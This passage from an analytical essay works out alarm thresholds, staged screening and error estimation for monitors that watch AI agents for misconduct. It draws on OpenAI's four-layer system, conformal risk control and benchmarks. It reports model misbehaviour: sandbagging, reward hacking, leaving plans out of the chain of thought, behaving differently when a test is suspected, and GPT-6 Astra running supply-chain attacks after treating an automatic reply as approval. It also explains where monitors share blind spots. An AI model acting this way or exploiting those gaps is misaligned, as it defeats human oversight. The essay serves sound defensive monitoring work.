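As C_M grows, the probability needed to justify an alarm shrinks towards zero. If a miss could be catastrophic, the cost rule seems to imply that the company should flag everything.

A monitor should flag everything when the response to a flag takes almost no resources. In the table of responses, logging every trajectory is the best choice for INTERNAL. Flagging everything can also make sense for a very small deployment. If a company runs 50 trials of a new agent with access to real systems, people can read all 50.

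Sending every trajectory to reviewers at INTERNAL achieves nothing by itself, because they would start with the highest scores and stop after the top 250, as if the company had set its threshold there. Once reviewers are at capacity, increasing C_M doesn't change which trajectories they should read.

It does change how much the company should pay for more capacity. If C_M were 1 million instead of 1,000, an extra review at INTERNAL would be worth almost 7,000 times its cost. So the argument from catastrophe supports hiring reviewers, building a better monitor, or taking dangerous access away from the agents. It also supports not running the agents at all, and a company that believed its C_M was that high would have to consider this seriously.

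Extending review to the lowest-scoring 95% of INTERNAL's traffic, so that everything is read, is worthwhile only if avoiding one miss justifies the roughly 8,600 reviews it takes to find a bad trajectory there. At CONSUMER, the figure is 860,000. Both figures assume that reviewers stay alert under the load, which the evidence on fatigue makes doubtful.

In a simulation by Turan, the policy with the lowest penalty sent almost everything to a person, because of how the penalties were set and how many test actions were dangerous (two-thirds). The penalty was 50 for letting through an action that a guard should block, 5 for letting through one that needs approval, and 1 for a false alarm. Turan notes that the 50-to-1 ratio was a choice and that a less extreme one would have changed the result. If INTERNAL's bad trajectories had the same mix of penalties, averaging about 21 per miss, its best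 false-positive rate would be around 0.2%, or 40 false alarms a week.

Nobody knows C_M precisely, and a small chance of disaster can dominate an estimate of it. Suppose a miss has a 99% chance of causing a loss of 100 units and a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1 million. The average loss is about 10,100, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance, which is a guess. Someone who thought the chance was 0.1% would get an average of about 1,100. A threshold that depended on C_M would therefore vary widely with whose guess was used.

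Review capacity determines INTERNAL's threshold whenever C_M, the harm of a miss measured in reviews, is above about 180. Two people who put C_M at 1,100 and 10,100 should therefore set the same threshold today and would disagree only about how many reviewers to hire. For CONSUMER, capacity determines the threshold when C_M is above about 45. The company needs a careful estimate of C_M only if it might be near or below these figures.

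A rough estimate of how bad missed cases and false alarms are can also be enough to choose between two monitors. *Cost Curves* (2006) discusses classifiers whose ROC curves cross, so that one is better at strict thresholds and the other at loose ones. An operator who can tell from the estimate whether to use a strict or a loose threshold can pick the better monitor.

### Grave harm to a single customer

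The example gave a miss at CONSUMER a weight of 10 and one at INTERNAL a weight of 1,000. Developers have some reason to think this way, since an internal agent can damage the systems everything else depends on. But a bad conversation can be disastrous for the person in it. According to a Business Today headline, one lawsuit claims that ChatGPT advised an Amazon engineer to stop taking seizure medication. The headline gives only the claim, and bad medical advice may be a mistake, which a misconduct monitor isn't meant to find. Still, a model that knowingly told users what they wanted to hear could do the same harm.

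An average can hide such cases. Suppose 99% of CONSUMER's bad trajectories cause 1 unit of harm each and the other 1% cause 901. The average is 10, as in the example. Five people a week suffer the severe harm, and the monitor misses more than four of them at the threshold that suits an average of 10. That comes to over 200 people a year, while most of the reviewers have nothing to do. The argument from repetition carries little weight here, because catching the tenth case doesn't help the first nine people.

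The cost rule can handle this if the company sets different values of C_M for different conversations. Elkan notes that costs may differ from case to case; for example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. Suppose all five severe cases fall among the 1% of conversations that concern health or self-harm, and the monitor works as well there as elsewhere. With C_M at 901 for those conversations, the best false-positive rate among them is about 0.09%. That adds about 460 false alarms a week and catches three of the five severe cases instead of fewer than one. Even if CONSUMER left its other alarms as they were, it would use only about 780 of its 2,000 reviews.

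This works only if the company counts the harm to the customer. A company that sets C_M by its own expected losses, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, will give little weight to injuries that nobody traces back to it. Some people would also object to adding up costs when that means weighing one person's life against thousands of small inconveniences. They might prefer a minimum catch rate for severe harms, whatever the total cost. At CONSUMER, catching 80% of the severe cases would produce about 5,000 false alarms a week in the health and self-harm conversations alone. The company would have to more than double its review team or find a monitor that is better at telling severe cases from the rest.

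## Screening in stages before a person looks

A company can use a better monitor without paying to run it on everything. A cheap monitor with a low threshold reads all the traffic and passes anything slightly suspicious to a more expensive monitor with a high threshold. People review only what both monitors flag, so their capacity limits only the number of alarms from the second monitor. For example, in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan passed about 2% of them on to Claude.

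### Multiplying the rates

Call the first stage's false-positive and catch rates *f*₁ and *t*₁. The second stage's rates, *f*₂ and *t*₂, count only the trajectories that the first stage passes on. A trajectory reaches a person only if both stages flag it, so the combined rates are

*f* = *f*₁*f*₂ and *t* = *t*₁*t*₂

Suppose a training run produces 1 million trajectories, of which 10 are bad, the same base rate as CONSUMER's. The first stage has a false-positive rate of 5% and a catch rate of 89%, as the example monitor does at its loosest setting. The second stage has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a catch rate of 85%. With these invented figures, the run looks like this:

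| | Harmless trajectories | Bad trajectories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole run | 999,990 | 10 |
| Passed to the second stage | 50,000 | 8.9 |
| Passed to people | 25 | 7.6 |

People would review about 33 alarms and find seven or eight bad trajectories. The two stages together have a false-positive rate of 0.0025%. At that rate, the example monitor alone would catch only about two of the ten bad trajectories. To catch seven or eight, it would raise about 5,500 false alarms. Reviewing those at 40 minutes each, the pace assumed for INTERNAL, would take roughly 3,700 hours, compared with 22 hours for the 33 alarms.

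Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, a flag from the first stage multiplies the odds that a trajectory is bad by *t*₁/*f*₁, about 18, and a flag from the second multiplies them by *t*₂/*f*₂, which is 1,700. Together they raise odds of 1 to 100,000 to about 3 to 10, so 23% of the alarms that reach people are real.

CONSUMER would benefit just as much. With the same two stages, its 50 million weekly trajectories would produce about 1,250 false alarms and 378 real ones. The total is almost exactly the number of alarms its reviewers already get from the single monitor, but they would find three times as many bad trajectories. Real cases would make up 23% of what they read instead of 8%, which should make reviewers less likely to overlook one.

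### Why the second stage has to be different

Running the same monitor twice would not help if it gave each trajectory the same score both times. The second stage would only apply a stricter threshold to the first stage's scores, and it would catch the same two bad trajectories. To improve on this, the second monitor has to be better at judging the evidence or have more of it.

A stronger model can help with judgement. Diario TI reports that in OpenAI's tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on Terra and Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6. Part of Sol's lead came from the prompt, which OpenAI had optimised for Sol, so the gap between the models themselves is smaller than the measured gap.

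Extra context can settle cases that even a very capable monitor couldn't judge from the text alone. An agent that writes about breaking into a server may be attacking a real company or doing an assigned security exercise, and a monitor given only the last few steps may have to flag both. If the second stage can look up the assignment, it can dismiss the exercise and still flag the attack, which lowers *f*₂ without lowering *t*₂.

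### When both stages make the same mistakes

The formula for *f* is exact if *f*₂ is measured on trajectories that the first stage has passed to the second. If a company instead tests its second monitor on ordinary harmless traffic, the rate it finds can be far too low.

Suppose the second monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary harmless traffic, which would be 500 trajectories in the training run. If its mistakes are independent of the first stage's, the first stage removes 95% of those 500, and 25 reach people. If the first stage wrongly flags the same 500, all of them reach people. The true number is probably in between, because anything that causes one monitor to flag harmless work, such as talk of passwords and exploits, may well cause the other to flag it too.

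In the worst case, the company would have to raise the second threshold until only 25 false alarms remained. If the second monitor's ROC curve has the same shape as the example monitor's, its catch rate would drop from 85% to about 61%. The two stages together would catch five or six of the ten bad trajectories instead of seven or eight. That is still more than two, because the second monitor is stronger, but the first stage would only save computing power and would no longer reduce false alarms.

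When both stages must flag a trajectory before a person reviews it, more bad trajectories reach review if the stages' misses overlap. Suppose the monitors catch 89% and 85% of all bad trajectories when each reads everything. If they never miss the same case, 74% reach review. If their misses are unrelated, 76% do, and if the second monitor also misses every case the first one misses, 85% do. Overlap is still dangerous because a second monitor with the same blind spot can't reveal what the first one is missing.

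Monitors that read the same text are especially likely to share a blind spot. If a model leaves its plan out of its chain of thought, every stage that relies on the chain of thought misses that evidence. OpenAI has said that if newer models keep getting harder to monitor, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misconduct. It is looking into alternatives, including reading the model's internal activity, according to a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

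Some evidence suggests that these two methods fail under different conditions. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* describes research by the UK's AI Security Institute on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes trained to detect deception did well, while a model that judged only the visible behaviour did worse as the tasks got harder. But the probes got worse in later experiments with larger models and harder tasks. Even if the two methods have different weaknesses on average, an operator still needs to know how often both fail on the same trajectory.

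### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four layers, numbered 0 to 3, each of which uses more computing power per case than the one before.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A probe can need little compute because it works on numbers the model already computed while writing, whereas a monitor that reads text has to process the whole text again. OpenAI tuned its probes to miss little, which is the right choice for a first stage because later stages can't recover what it drops.

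Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published designs in which probes screen exchanges first and pass suspicious ones to a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Anthropic's probes read the user's message and the model's answer, and look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read only the user's message and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Known tricks for getting round Google DeepMind's safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time. Both systems look for misuse by people, so they don't show whether a model could learn during training to hide its own misconduct from a probe.

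Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) deals more directly with model misbehavior. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect the hacking as it happens.

Layer 1 is the reviewer model, which reads the agent's recent work with the same context the agent had when it acted, according to Diario TI. This helps it judge whether the agent had permission for what it did, but also means it may miss something that happened much earlier in a long task.

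Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the monitored agent's whole history, including parts the monitored agent could no longer see. NDTV Profit reports that it can also check what an evaluation was for and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. One looks for security incidents that need intervention, such as an agent escaping its test environment, and the other looks for behaviour that deserves further research even if it poses no immediate danger. The same trajectory can therefore be a false alarm for one investigator and a real alarm for the other.

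Layer 3 applies to sensitive workloads, including training runs, evaluations and internal use of Codex. It compares the conversation record with outside evidence, such as network logs, other system data and reports of past incidents, before deciding whether to alert a person. For other workloads, the security investigator in layer 2 can alert people directly.

The network logs are valuable because they don't depend on what the model writes. If an agent claims it stayed inside its test environment but the logs show a connection to an outside server, the claim is false. If an agent wrote at length about attacking a server but the logs show that nothing left the test environment, the alarm may be much less urgent. However, layer 3 examines only cases that earlier layers have passed on, so if layer 1 misses a case, a suspicious connection in the logs will go unnoticed unless something else monitors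 them.

With four layers, the combined catch rate is the product of the layers' individual rates. If each layer catches 95% of the bad trajectories it receives, 81% of all bad trajectories reach a person. If each catches 90%, 66% do. Adding a layer makes sense only if it removes many false alarms for each real case it drops. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real system.

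### The random 5% and the traffic that skips the probes

In the invented training run, sending a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the second stage, as OpenAI does, would nearly double that stage's load, adding about 47,500 trajectories to its 50,000. If the second stage also wrongly flagged 0.05% of these, people would get about 24 more false alarms. The sample would catch one extra bad trajectory about every 20 runs.

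That is a very poor yield unless the probes completely miss some kind of misconduct. If the run contained 100 bad trajectories of that kind, about five would reach the second stage, which would flag about four if it could recognise them. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, which Anthropic used for some of its internal traffic, the chance of reading even one of the 100 would be only 18%.

The operator can also use the sample to measure how much the stages' false alarms overlap. This means comparing the second monitor's false alarm rate on trajectories the probes passed on to it with its rate on the random ones. If the two rates are about equal, the monitors' mistakes are largely unrelated. If almost all the false alarms come from trajectories the probes passed on, the probes are removing few of the second monitor's mistakes.

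Reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to layer 1. The invented training run would therefore skip the probes at OpenAI if it involved one of these models. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to "the sensitivity of the probes", which may mean that the probes flag so much of this traffic that screening it saves little work.

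Skipping the first stage can make sense even when it works well. Suppose INTERNAL had the stronger monitor from the training run, with an ROC curve of the same shape as the example monitor's. If that monitor read all 20,000 weekly trajectories at a false-positive rate of 1%, it would catch about 19 of the 20 bad ones and raise 200 false alarms, which fits the review budget. With a first stage that catches 89%, INTERNAL could never catch more than about 18, however good the second stage was. If a miss does great harm, one more catch a week may be well worth 19,000 more readings. For CONSUMER, skipping the first stage would mean more than 47 million extra readings a week.

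### Separate budgets for computing power and people

A system with two stages has to satisfy two limits. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the computing power that each monitor needs to read one trajectory, *K* the computing power available for monitoring *N* trajectories, and *B* the number of reviews people can do. When misconduct is rare, the limits are approximately

*N*(*c*₁ + *f*₁*c*₂) ≤ *K* and *Nf*₁*f*₂ ≤ *B*

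The first threshold determines how many trajectories go to the expensive monitor, and therefore how much the company spends on computing. The second determines how many alarms reach people.

The next table shows how these limits interact in the training run. It uses invented figures for computing power: the first monitor uses 1% as much as the model it watches, and the second uses 50%. Each row allows 25 false alarms to reach human reviewers. The table also assumes that the second monitor again has an ROC curve shaped like the example monitor's and that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes.

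| Harmless trajectories passed on (*f*₁) | *t*₁ | *f*₂ | *t*₂ | Bad trajectories caught, of 10 | Added computing power |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 80% | 0.25% | 92% | 7.3 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 89% | 0.05% | 85% | 7.6 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 92% | 0.025% | 81% | 7.4 | 6% |
| All (no first stage) | 100% | 0.0025% | 61% | 6.1 | 50% |

Passing on 1% of harmless trajectories instead of 5% would cut the second monitor's work by four-fifths and lose only about one bad trajectory every four or five runs. Passing on more than 5% gives the second monitor more work and catches fewer bad trajectories. Because people can read only 25 false alarms, the second monitor has to be stricter with every extra harmless trajectory it receives. If the two monitors share many of their false alarms, the extra trajectories would rarely trigger the second monitor, so it wouldn't need to become as much stricter and fewer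 catches would be lost.

Part of the penalty arises because this design doesn't use the first score after a trajectory passes the threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the operator would do at least as well by ranking trajectories on the joint likelihood ratio of both scores. A trajectory that barely passed the first stage would then need a very high second score to reach a person, while one near the top of the first ranking could reach a person with a lower second score. But the operator has to estimate those ratios from past cases, and with so few bad trajectories, a complicated rule might fit old examples and fail on new ones.

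Developers have published little about what monitoring costs them. OpenAI's August estimate of roughly 20% covers all the stages together, and the cost varies substantially between workloads. At that time, OpenAI described probes that check every token, or fragment of text, the model generates. The cost may have changed, particularly if more traffic now skips the probes. In the invented example, reading everything with the second monitor costs 14 times as much as using both stages, so the average cost would depend heavily on the share of traffic that skips the probes.

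The 20% isn't a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, as Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out, but people have also misread it as a share of everything the company spends. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and didn't say how much of its total computing power it monitors. Xataka found no comparable figure from Anthropic, which in its published safety plans says only that such measures may affect productivity.

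Budgets for computing power and human review are only partly interchangeable. With more computing power, a stronger monitor can dismiss false alarms before they reach people, but someone still has to judge the cases that remain. If reviewers are already at capacity, paying for a more sensitive first stage may only give the second stage more to reject. INTERNAL's reviewers, by contrast, can handle a false-positive rate of 1% from the stronger monitor, so the number of bad trajectories caught there depends mainly on whether the company will pay to have that monitor read everything.

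## Measuring a monitor's errors before choosing its threshold

The calculations so far have treated *t* and *f* as known, but an operator has to estimate both. Harmless trajectories are plentiful, but so few raise alarms at a strict threshold that the operator needs a very large sample to count any. The miss rate is also hard to estimate, because bad trajectories are scarce and the operator has to count the ones nobody noticed.

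### How many harmless trajectories a test needs

If the monitor reads *n* harmless trajectories and raises no alarm, the operator can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate *f* is at most about 3/*n*, by the same rule that bounds a base rate. About 300 harmless trajectories with no alarms are therefore enough to show that *f* is below 1%, which is roughly what INTERNAL needs. CONSUMER needs *f* to be about 0.003%, which takes 100,000 harmless trajectories with no alarms.

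Samples this small also lower the catch rate, because to see no false alarms the operator has to set the threshold above every score in the sample, which is usually stricter than necessary. With 300 trajectories, the true *f* at such a threshold averages about 0.33%, where the example monitor catches 71% of bad trajectories instead of 80%. With 100,000, it averages 0.001%, and CONSUMER's catch rate drops from 25% to 17.5%.

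A larger sample lets the operator choose a lower threshold and count the false alarms at that threshold. The 95% intervals in the next table show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one, accounting only for chance in sampling.

| Deployment | Harmless trajectories tested | False alarms seen | Plausible range for *f* | False alarms per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| INTERNAL | 5,000 | 50 | 0.74% to 1.3% | 150 to 260 |
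| CONSUMER | 100,000 | 3 | 0.0006% to 0.009% | 310 to 4,400 |
| CONSUMER | 3.3 million | 100 | 0.0025% to 0.0037% | 1,200 to 1,800 |

The estimate in the middle row is too imprecise to show whether CONSUMER's reviewers will be mostly idle or have more than twice as many alarms as they can read. Its precision depends on how many false alarms the operator counts, and counting 100 gives a margin of about 20% either way.

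Misconduct is so rare at CONSUMER that the company can get that estimate by running the monitor on 3.3 million ordinary conversations and having people check only the alarms. The sample would contain about 33 bad trajectories, of which the monitor would flag about eight. Reviewers would read roughly 108 alarms, about 5% of one week's reviews, and find that 100 were false. This method fails where misconduct is common, because the operator cannot assume that nearly all the traffic is harmless.

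The intervals also assume that the trajectories are independent. If INTERNAL's 5,000 trajectories came from 50 projects, and those from the same project tended to look similarly suspicious, the sample would provide much less information than 5,000 independent trajectories.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses such a sample to set a threshold with a guarantee. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used it to build a simple monitor, the CRC Monitor. A separate model, the verifier, scores the safety of a model's output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. The method calibrates the threshold without changing the verifier.

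With suspicion scores, where high means bad, the procedure is:

1. Collect *n* harmless trajectories from the deployment.
2. Record the highest score that each one reaches at any step.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many of these scores exceed it. Call this number *k*.
4. Calculate (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is slightly more than the observed share, *k*/*n*.
5. Choose the lowest threshold at which the result is still within the limit on *f*.

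The added 1 accounts for the next trajectory. Suppose there are 999 harmless trajectories and the limit is 1%. Step 4 allows nine of them to exceed the threshold, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the next harmless trajectory comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 1% probability.

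The same formula sets a minimum sample size. Even with no false alarms, step 4 gives 1/(*n* + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 harmless trajectories and a 0.003% limit needs at least 33,333. With fewer, no threshold qualifies. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) states the usual convention for this case in the general method, which is to use the most conservative setting available. For a monitor, that setting is to never raise an alarm.

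These minimums are a third of the earlier ones because the guarantee is weaker. It keeps *f* within the limit on average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, but *f* can still exceed the limit for a particular sample. If INTERNAL calibrated on 99 trajectories, the chance that the true *f* was above 1% would be 37% (0.99^99). With 299, step 4 would let two of them exceed the threshold, and the chance would be about 42%. To lower it to 5%, the company would have to set the threshold above all 299 scores.

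Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter guarantee, which keeps *f* within the limit for all but a chosen share of possible samples. With 5,000 harmless trajectories and a 1% limit, the average guarantee allows 49 to exceed the threshold. A guarantee with 95% confidence allows only about 38, which would lower the example monitor's catch rate by about two percentage points. They suggest the stricter guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there is enough data. Gao traces minimum sample sizes of this kind to work that predates AI monitoring, on classifiers that limit one type of error.

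Neither version guarantees that the monitor will catch anything. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research, the CRC Monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset and 32% in another, with the same 20% limit on false alarms. The first dataset's verifier was trained for that exact task, while the second's was a general safety classifier. Schirmer and colleagues found a similar gap when they replaced the verifier with the model's own confidence in each word, a signal that takes almost no extra computation. At a false-positive rate of about 30%, the share of wrong mathematical answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

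The procedure can also use known bad trajectories to choose a threshold that limits the miss rate. But one threshold often can't satisfy both this limit and the limit on false positives. To miss no more than 10% of bad trajectories, the example monitor would need a false-positive rate above 5%, which means more than 1,000 false alarms a week at INTERNAL. This version of the procedure also needs many bad examples. Schirmer and colleagues had them because one of the models they monitored got 74% of its mathematics problems wrong.

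### When the traffic changes

The ranking argument works only if the new trajectory is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them all would not change their joint probability. A trajectory's place in the order then does not predict its score. Calibration data from a public benchmark rarely meet this condition, and last month's traffic may not either.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of INTERNAL's harmless work is ordinary coding, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and 10% is security research, with a rate of 8.2%. The overall rate is then 1%. If security research grows to 30% of the harmless work, while the monitor and the agents' behavior on each kind of task stay the same, the overall rate rises to 2.6% and INTERNAL gets about 520 false alarms a week instead of 200.

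*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) measured something similar for monitors that check AI agents' tool calls. A threshold fixed under one test condition did not carry over reliably to another. The mean violation rate rose to 4.8%, and the worst case was 60%. Calibrating separately for each field of a tool call kept the rate at or below 0.06%. INTERNAL could likewise set one threshold for coding and another for security research, though each would need its own calibration sample.

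### Three ways to look for misses

The simplest way to estimate the miss rate is to stage misconduct and see how much of it the monitor catches. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to carry out a second task alongside their assigned one while another model reviewed their actions. How often the reviewer noticed the second task depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a miss rate measured with one agent may not hold for a newer one.

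Staged cases come with correct labels, and the operator can make as many as it likes. If the monitor catches 80 out of 100, its catch rate on cases of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Real cases may differ, though, partly because models often notice that they are in a test and may then behave or reason differently. Exame reports that in a November study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions studied from real use of Codex. OpenAI also expects staged tests to yield less evidence as models become better behaved, because the tests will produce less misconduct to detect.

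Replaying past incidents avoids the problem of artificial cases. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's wider search found its four known incidents again. But there are few incidents to replay, and a developer usually improves its monitor after studying them, so a good result partly reflects fixes for problems the developer already knew about.

New models can also fail in ways that earlier ones did not. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports on simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. A monitor tested only on GPT-5.5's failures in those simulations would not have been tested on any such attack. The institute considers past incidents a valuable guide but calls detecting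 new kinds of failure an urgent open question.

Some operators can collect real cases from their own tests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a monitor that looks for cheating in the institute's evaluations, where nobody had told the models to cheat. Staff estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. People tend to find the obvious examples, which are probably also easier for a monitor to catch, so the estimated miss rate is likely too low. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

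The third method is to read a random sample of the trajectories that raised no alarm. Only this method measures misses in the deployment itself, including kinds of misconduct nobody thought to stage, but it is extremely slow. The next table uses the thresholds that fit each review budget, with *f* at 1% for INTERNAL and 0.003% for CONSUMER, and assumes that reviewers recognise every bad trajectory they read.

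| | INTERNAL | CONSUMER |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unflagged trajectories per week | 19,784 | 49,998,374 |
| Bad trajectories among them | 4 | 374 |
| Average number read to find one miss | 4,900 | 134,000 |
| Time needed, if reviewers do nothing else | 20 weeks | 67 weeks |
| Number read for a 95% chance of finding a miss | 15,000 | 400,000 |
| Time needed, if reviewers do nothing else | 59 weeks | 200 weeks |

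If reviewers recognised only 70% of the cases, each figure would rise by more than 40%. Finding one miss also isn't enough to estimate the miss rate well. The search takes even longer with a better monitor, because there are fewer misses to find.

A sample with no misses can still be informative at INTERNAL. If reviewers read 5,000 unflagged trajectories and found nothing, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor missed no more than about 12 a week. Since the monitor catches 16 a week, its catch rate would be at least 57%. If CONSUMER's reviewers spent a whole week reading 2,000 unflagged conversations and found nothing, up to 75,000 misses a week would be plausible. The company would know only that the catch rate was above 0.17%.

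### Making random review cheaper

An operator can find more misses with the same number of reviews by sampling some score bands more heavily than others. At CONSUMER, about 174 of the 374 weekly misses score just below the threshold, among the most suspicious 0.1% of traffic. Reviewers would find about one miss per 280 trajectories there, compared with one per 134,000 when sampling at random. To estimate the total, the operator divides the number of misses found in each band by the share of that band reviewers read, then adds the results. If reviewers read a tenth of the band just below the threshold and find 17 misses, that band probably contains about 170.

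The monitor scores the other 200 misses no higher than many harmless conversations, and reviewers would have to read about 250,000 low-scoring trajectories to find one of these misses. They matter most for discovering a blind spot, so an operator that sampled only near the threshold would overestimate how well the monitor works.

A different monitor can search the low-scoring traffic much faster than people can. OpenAI uses its random 5% sample this way. Suppose INTERNAL ran another monitor with the same error rates over a week's unflagged traffic. If the two monitors' mistakes were unrelated, the second would raise about 200 alarms, and three of them would be cases the first had missed. People could check all the alarms in less than a week. But any case that both monitors missed would stay hidden, so the company would overestimate its catch rate.

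INTERNAL could reasonably use staged cases for a first estimate of *t*, run the second monitor every few months to check that estimate, and replay every incident as a minimum test for any new monitor. CONSUMER more or less has to rely on staged cases and a second monitor, since people alone can't read enough of its traffic.

### Error rates on a public benchmark

*AutoMonitor-Bench* illustrates how much error rates vary between monitors. Yang and colleagues built 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one response that showed misconduct and one harmless response to the same task. They asked 22 models which responses showed misconduct, and miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%.

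The study also compared two prompts, one that asked only for a verdict and one that told the monitor to quote evidence for any misconduct it reported.

| Monitor | Miss rate: verdict only | Miss rate: with evidence | False-positive rate: verdict only | False-positive rate: with evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
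| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

For the first three models, asking for evidence reduced misses and increased false alarms, much as a lower threshold would. Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds, so the second prompt was better for that model. Changing a prompt's wording can therefore move a monitor along its ROC curve or change the curve itself, and an operator can't tell which without measuring both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

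The miss rate depended just as much on the type of misconduct. With the first prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety and permission violations but 33% of the cases in which a misleading hint had swayed a model's answer. Training a monitor on one type didn't help much with others. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of cases in which code exploited a loophole in the task.

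At a false-positive rate of 36%, INTERNAL would get about 7,200 false alarms a week. These models might still be useful there. In the benchmark, they gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so there was no threshold to raise. The harmless responses were also unusually hard to judge, because each answered the same request as a bad one and many of those requests contained a deliberate temptation. Most real traffic is more routine. The benchmark is useful for comparing monitors and prompts, but its error rates can't be used in calculations for a real deployment.

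### Whether the monitor should read the reasoning

A monitor's error rates can depend as much on what it reads as on which model it runs on. Two results mentioned earlier suggest that showing a monitor the chain of thought can make it miss more. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, adding the chain of thought raised the miss rate from 19% to 51%. In METR's incident at Anthropic, the monitor flagged about 1% of actions with the reasoning visible and about 50% without it. At the institute's rates, a monitor would miss about four of INTERNAL's 20 bad trajectories a week without the chain of thought and about ten with it.

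The reliability of these results depends on unpublished details, including how many records the institute compared. With 100 separate records under each condition, the 32-point rise would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. With 20, the margin would be 28 points, and the true effect could be small. Exame reports that OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. METR's figures come from a single incident, and neither result includes a false-positive rate.

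The monitors may have accepted excuses in the reasoning, and Diario TI interprets METR's figures the same way. The institute's other simulations show how such an excuse can arise. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval. A monitor that read the reasoning as well as the actions would see a claim that somebody had allowed the attack, which a monitor that read only the actions would not see.

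Much more evidence favors letting monitors read the chain of thought. Monitors that read it did better than those that read only actions and final outputs in almost every setting across OpenAI's 24 test environments. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped more when it could see the reasoning. One exception was a test of whether models' reasoning reveals that they are trying to please the user, where monitors did poorly.

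*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints and looked for signs that the hints had influenced them. A monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the influence, and over 90% for two of the models. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint, so a monitor looking for an admission would have missed those even if it read both.

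That last figure depends heavily on the models and the test. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test because they didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

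These results are compatible. Reasoning helps a monitor when it reveals something the actions don't show, such as reliance on a hint. It can hurt when the actions are already suspicious and the reasoning makes them seem justified. An operator can't tell in advance which case will be more common in its own deployment, so it should test the monitor on the same trajectories with and without the reasoning, setting a separate threshold for each version so that both have the same false-positive rate. With a shared threshold, a version that flags fewer trajectories overall will look worse than it is.

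A threshold is therefore valid only for one monitor, reading one kind of input, in one deployment. A company that keeps its old threshold after adding the chain of thought to the monitor's input, rewriting the prompt or replacing the agent no longer knows either error rate. Rechecking *f* is fairly quick. INTERNAL would have its 100 false alarms after half a week of traffic. To recheck *t*, the company can rerun its staged cases if only the monitor or its input has changed, but it needs new cases for a new agent or deployment.

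INTERNAL could also keep both versions and review a trajectory if either raises an alarm. To keep the combined false-positive rate within 1%, it could set each version's threshold to give a rate of 0.5%, at which the example monitor catches about 75% of bad trajectories. If the two versions missed the same cases, together they would still catch about 75%, five percentage points less than one version at 1%. If their misses were unrelated, they would catch about 94%.

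## How the same alarm is handled in training, internal use and customer deployments

OpenAI uses versions of one monitoring system on its training runs, its own staff's agents and some customers' agents. An alarm from a frontier training run can wake an engineer at night, but the same alarm from an employee's coding agent does not. If the agent belongs to a customer, OpenAI normally leaves the review to that customer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described systems that mostly review agents' work after it is done.

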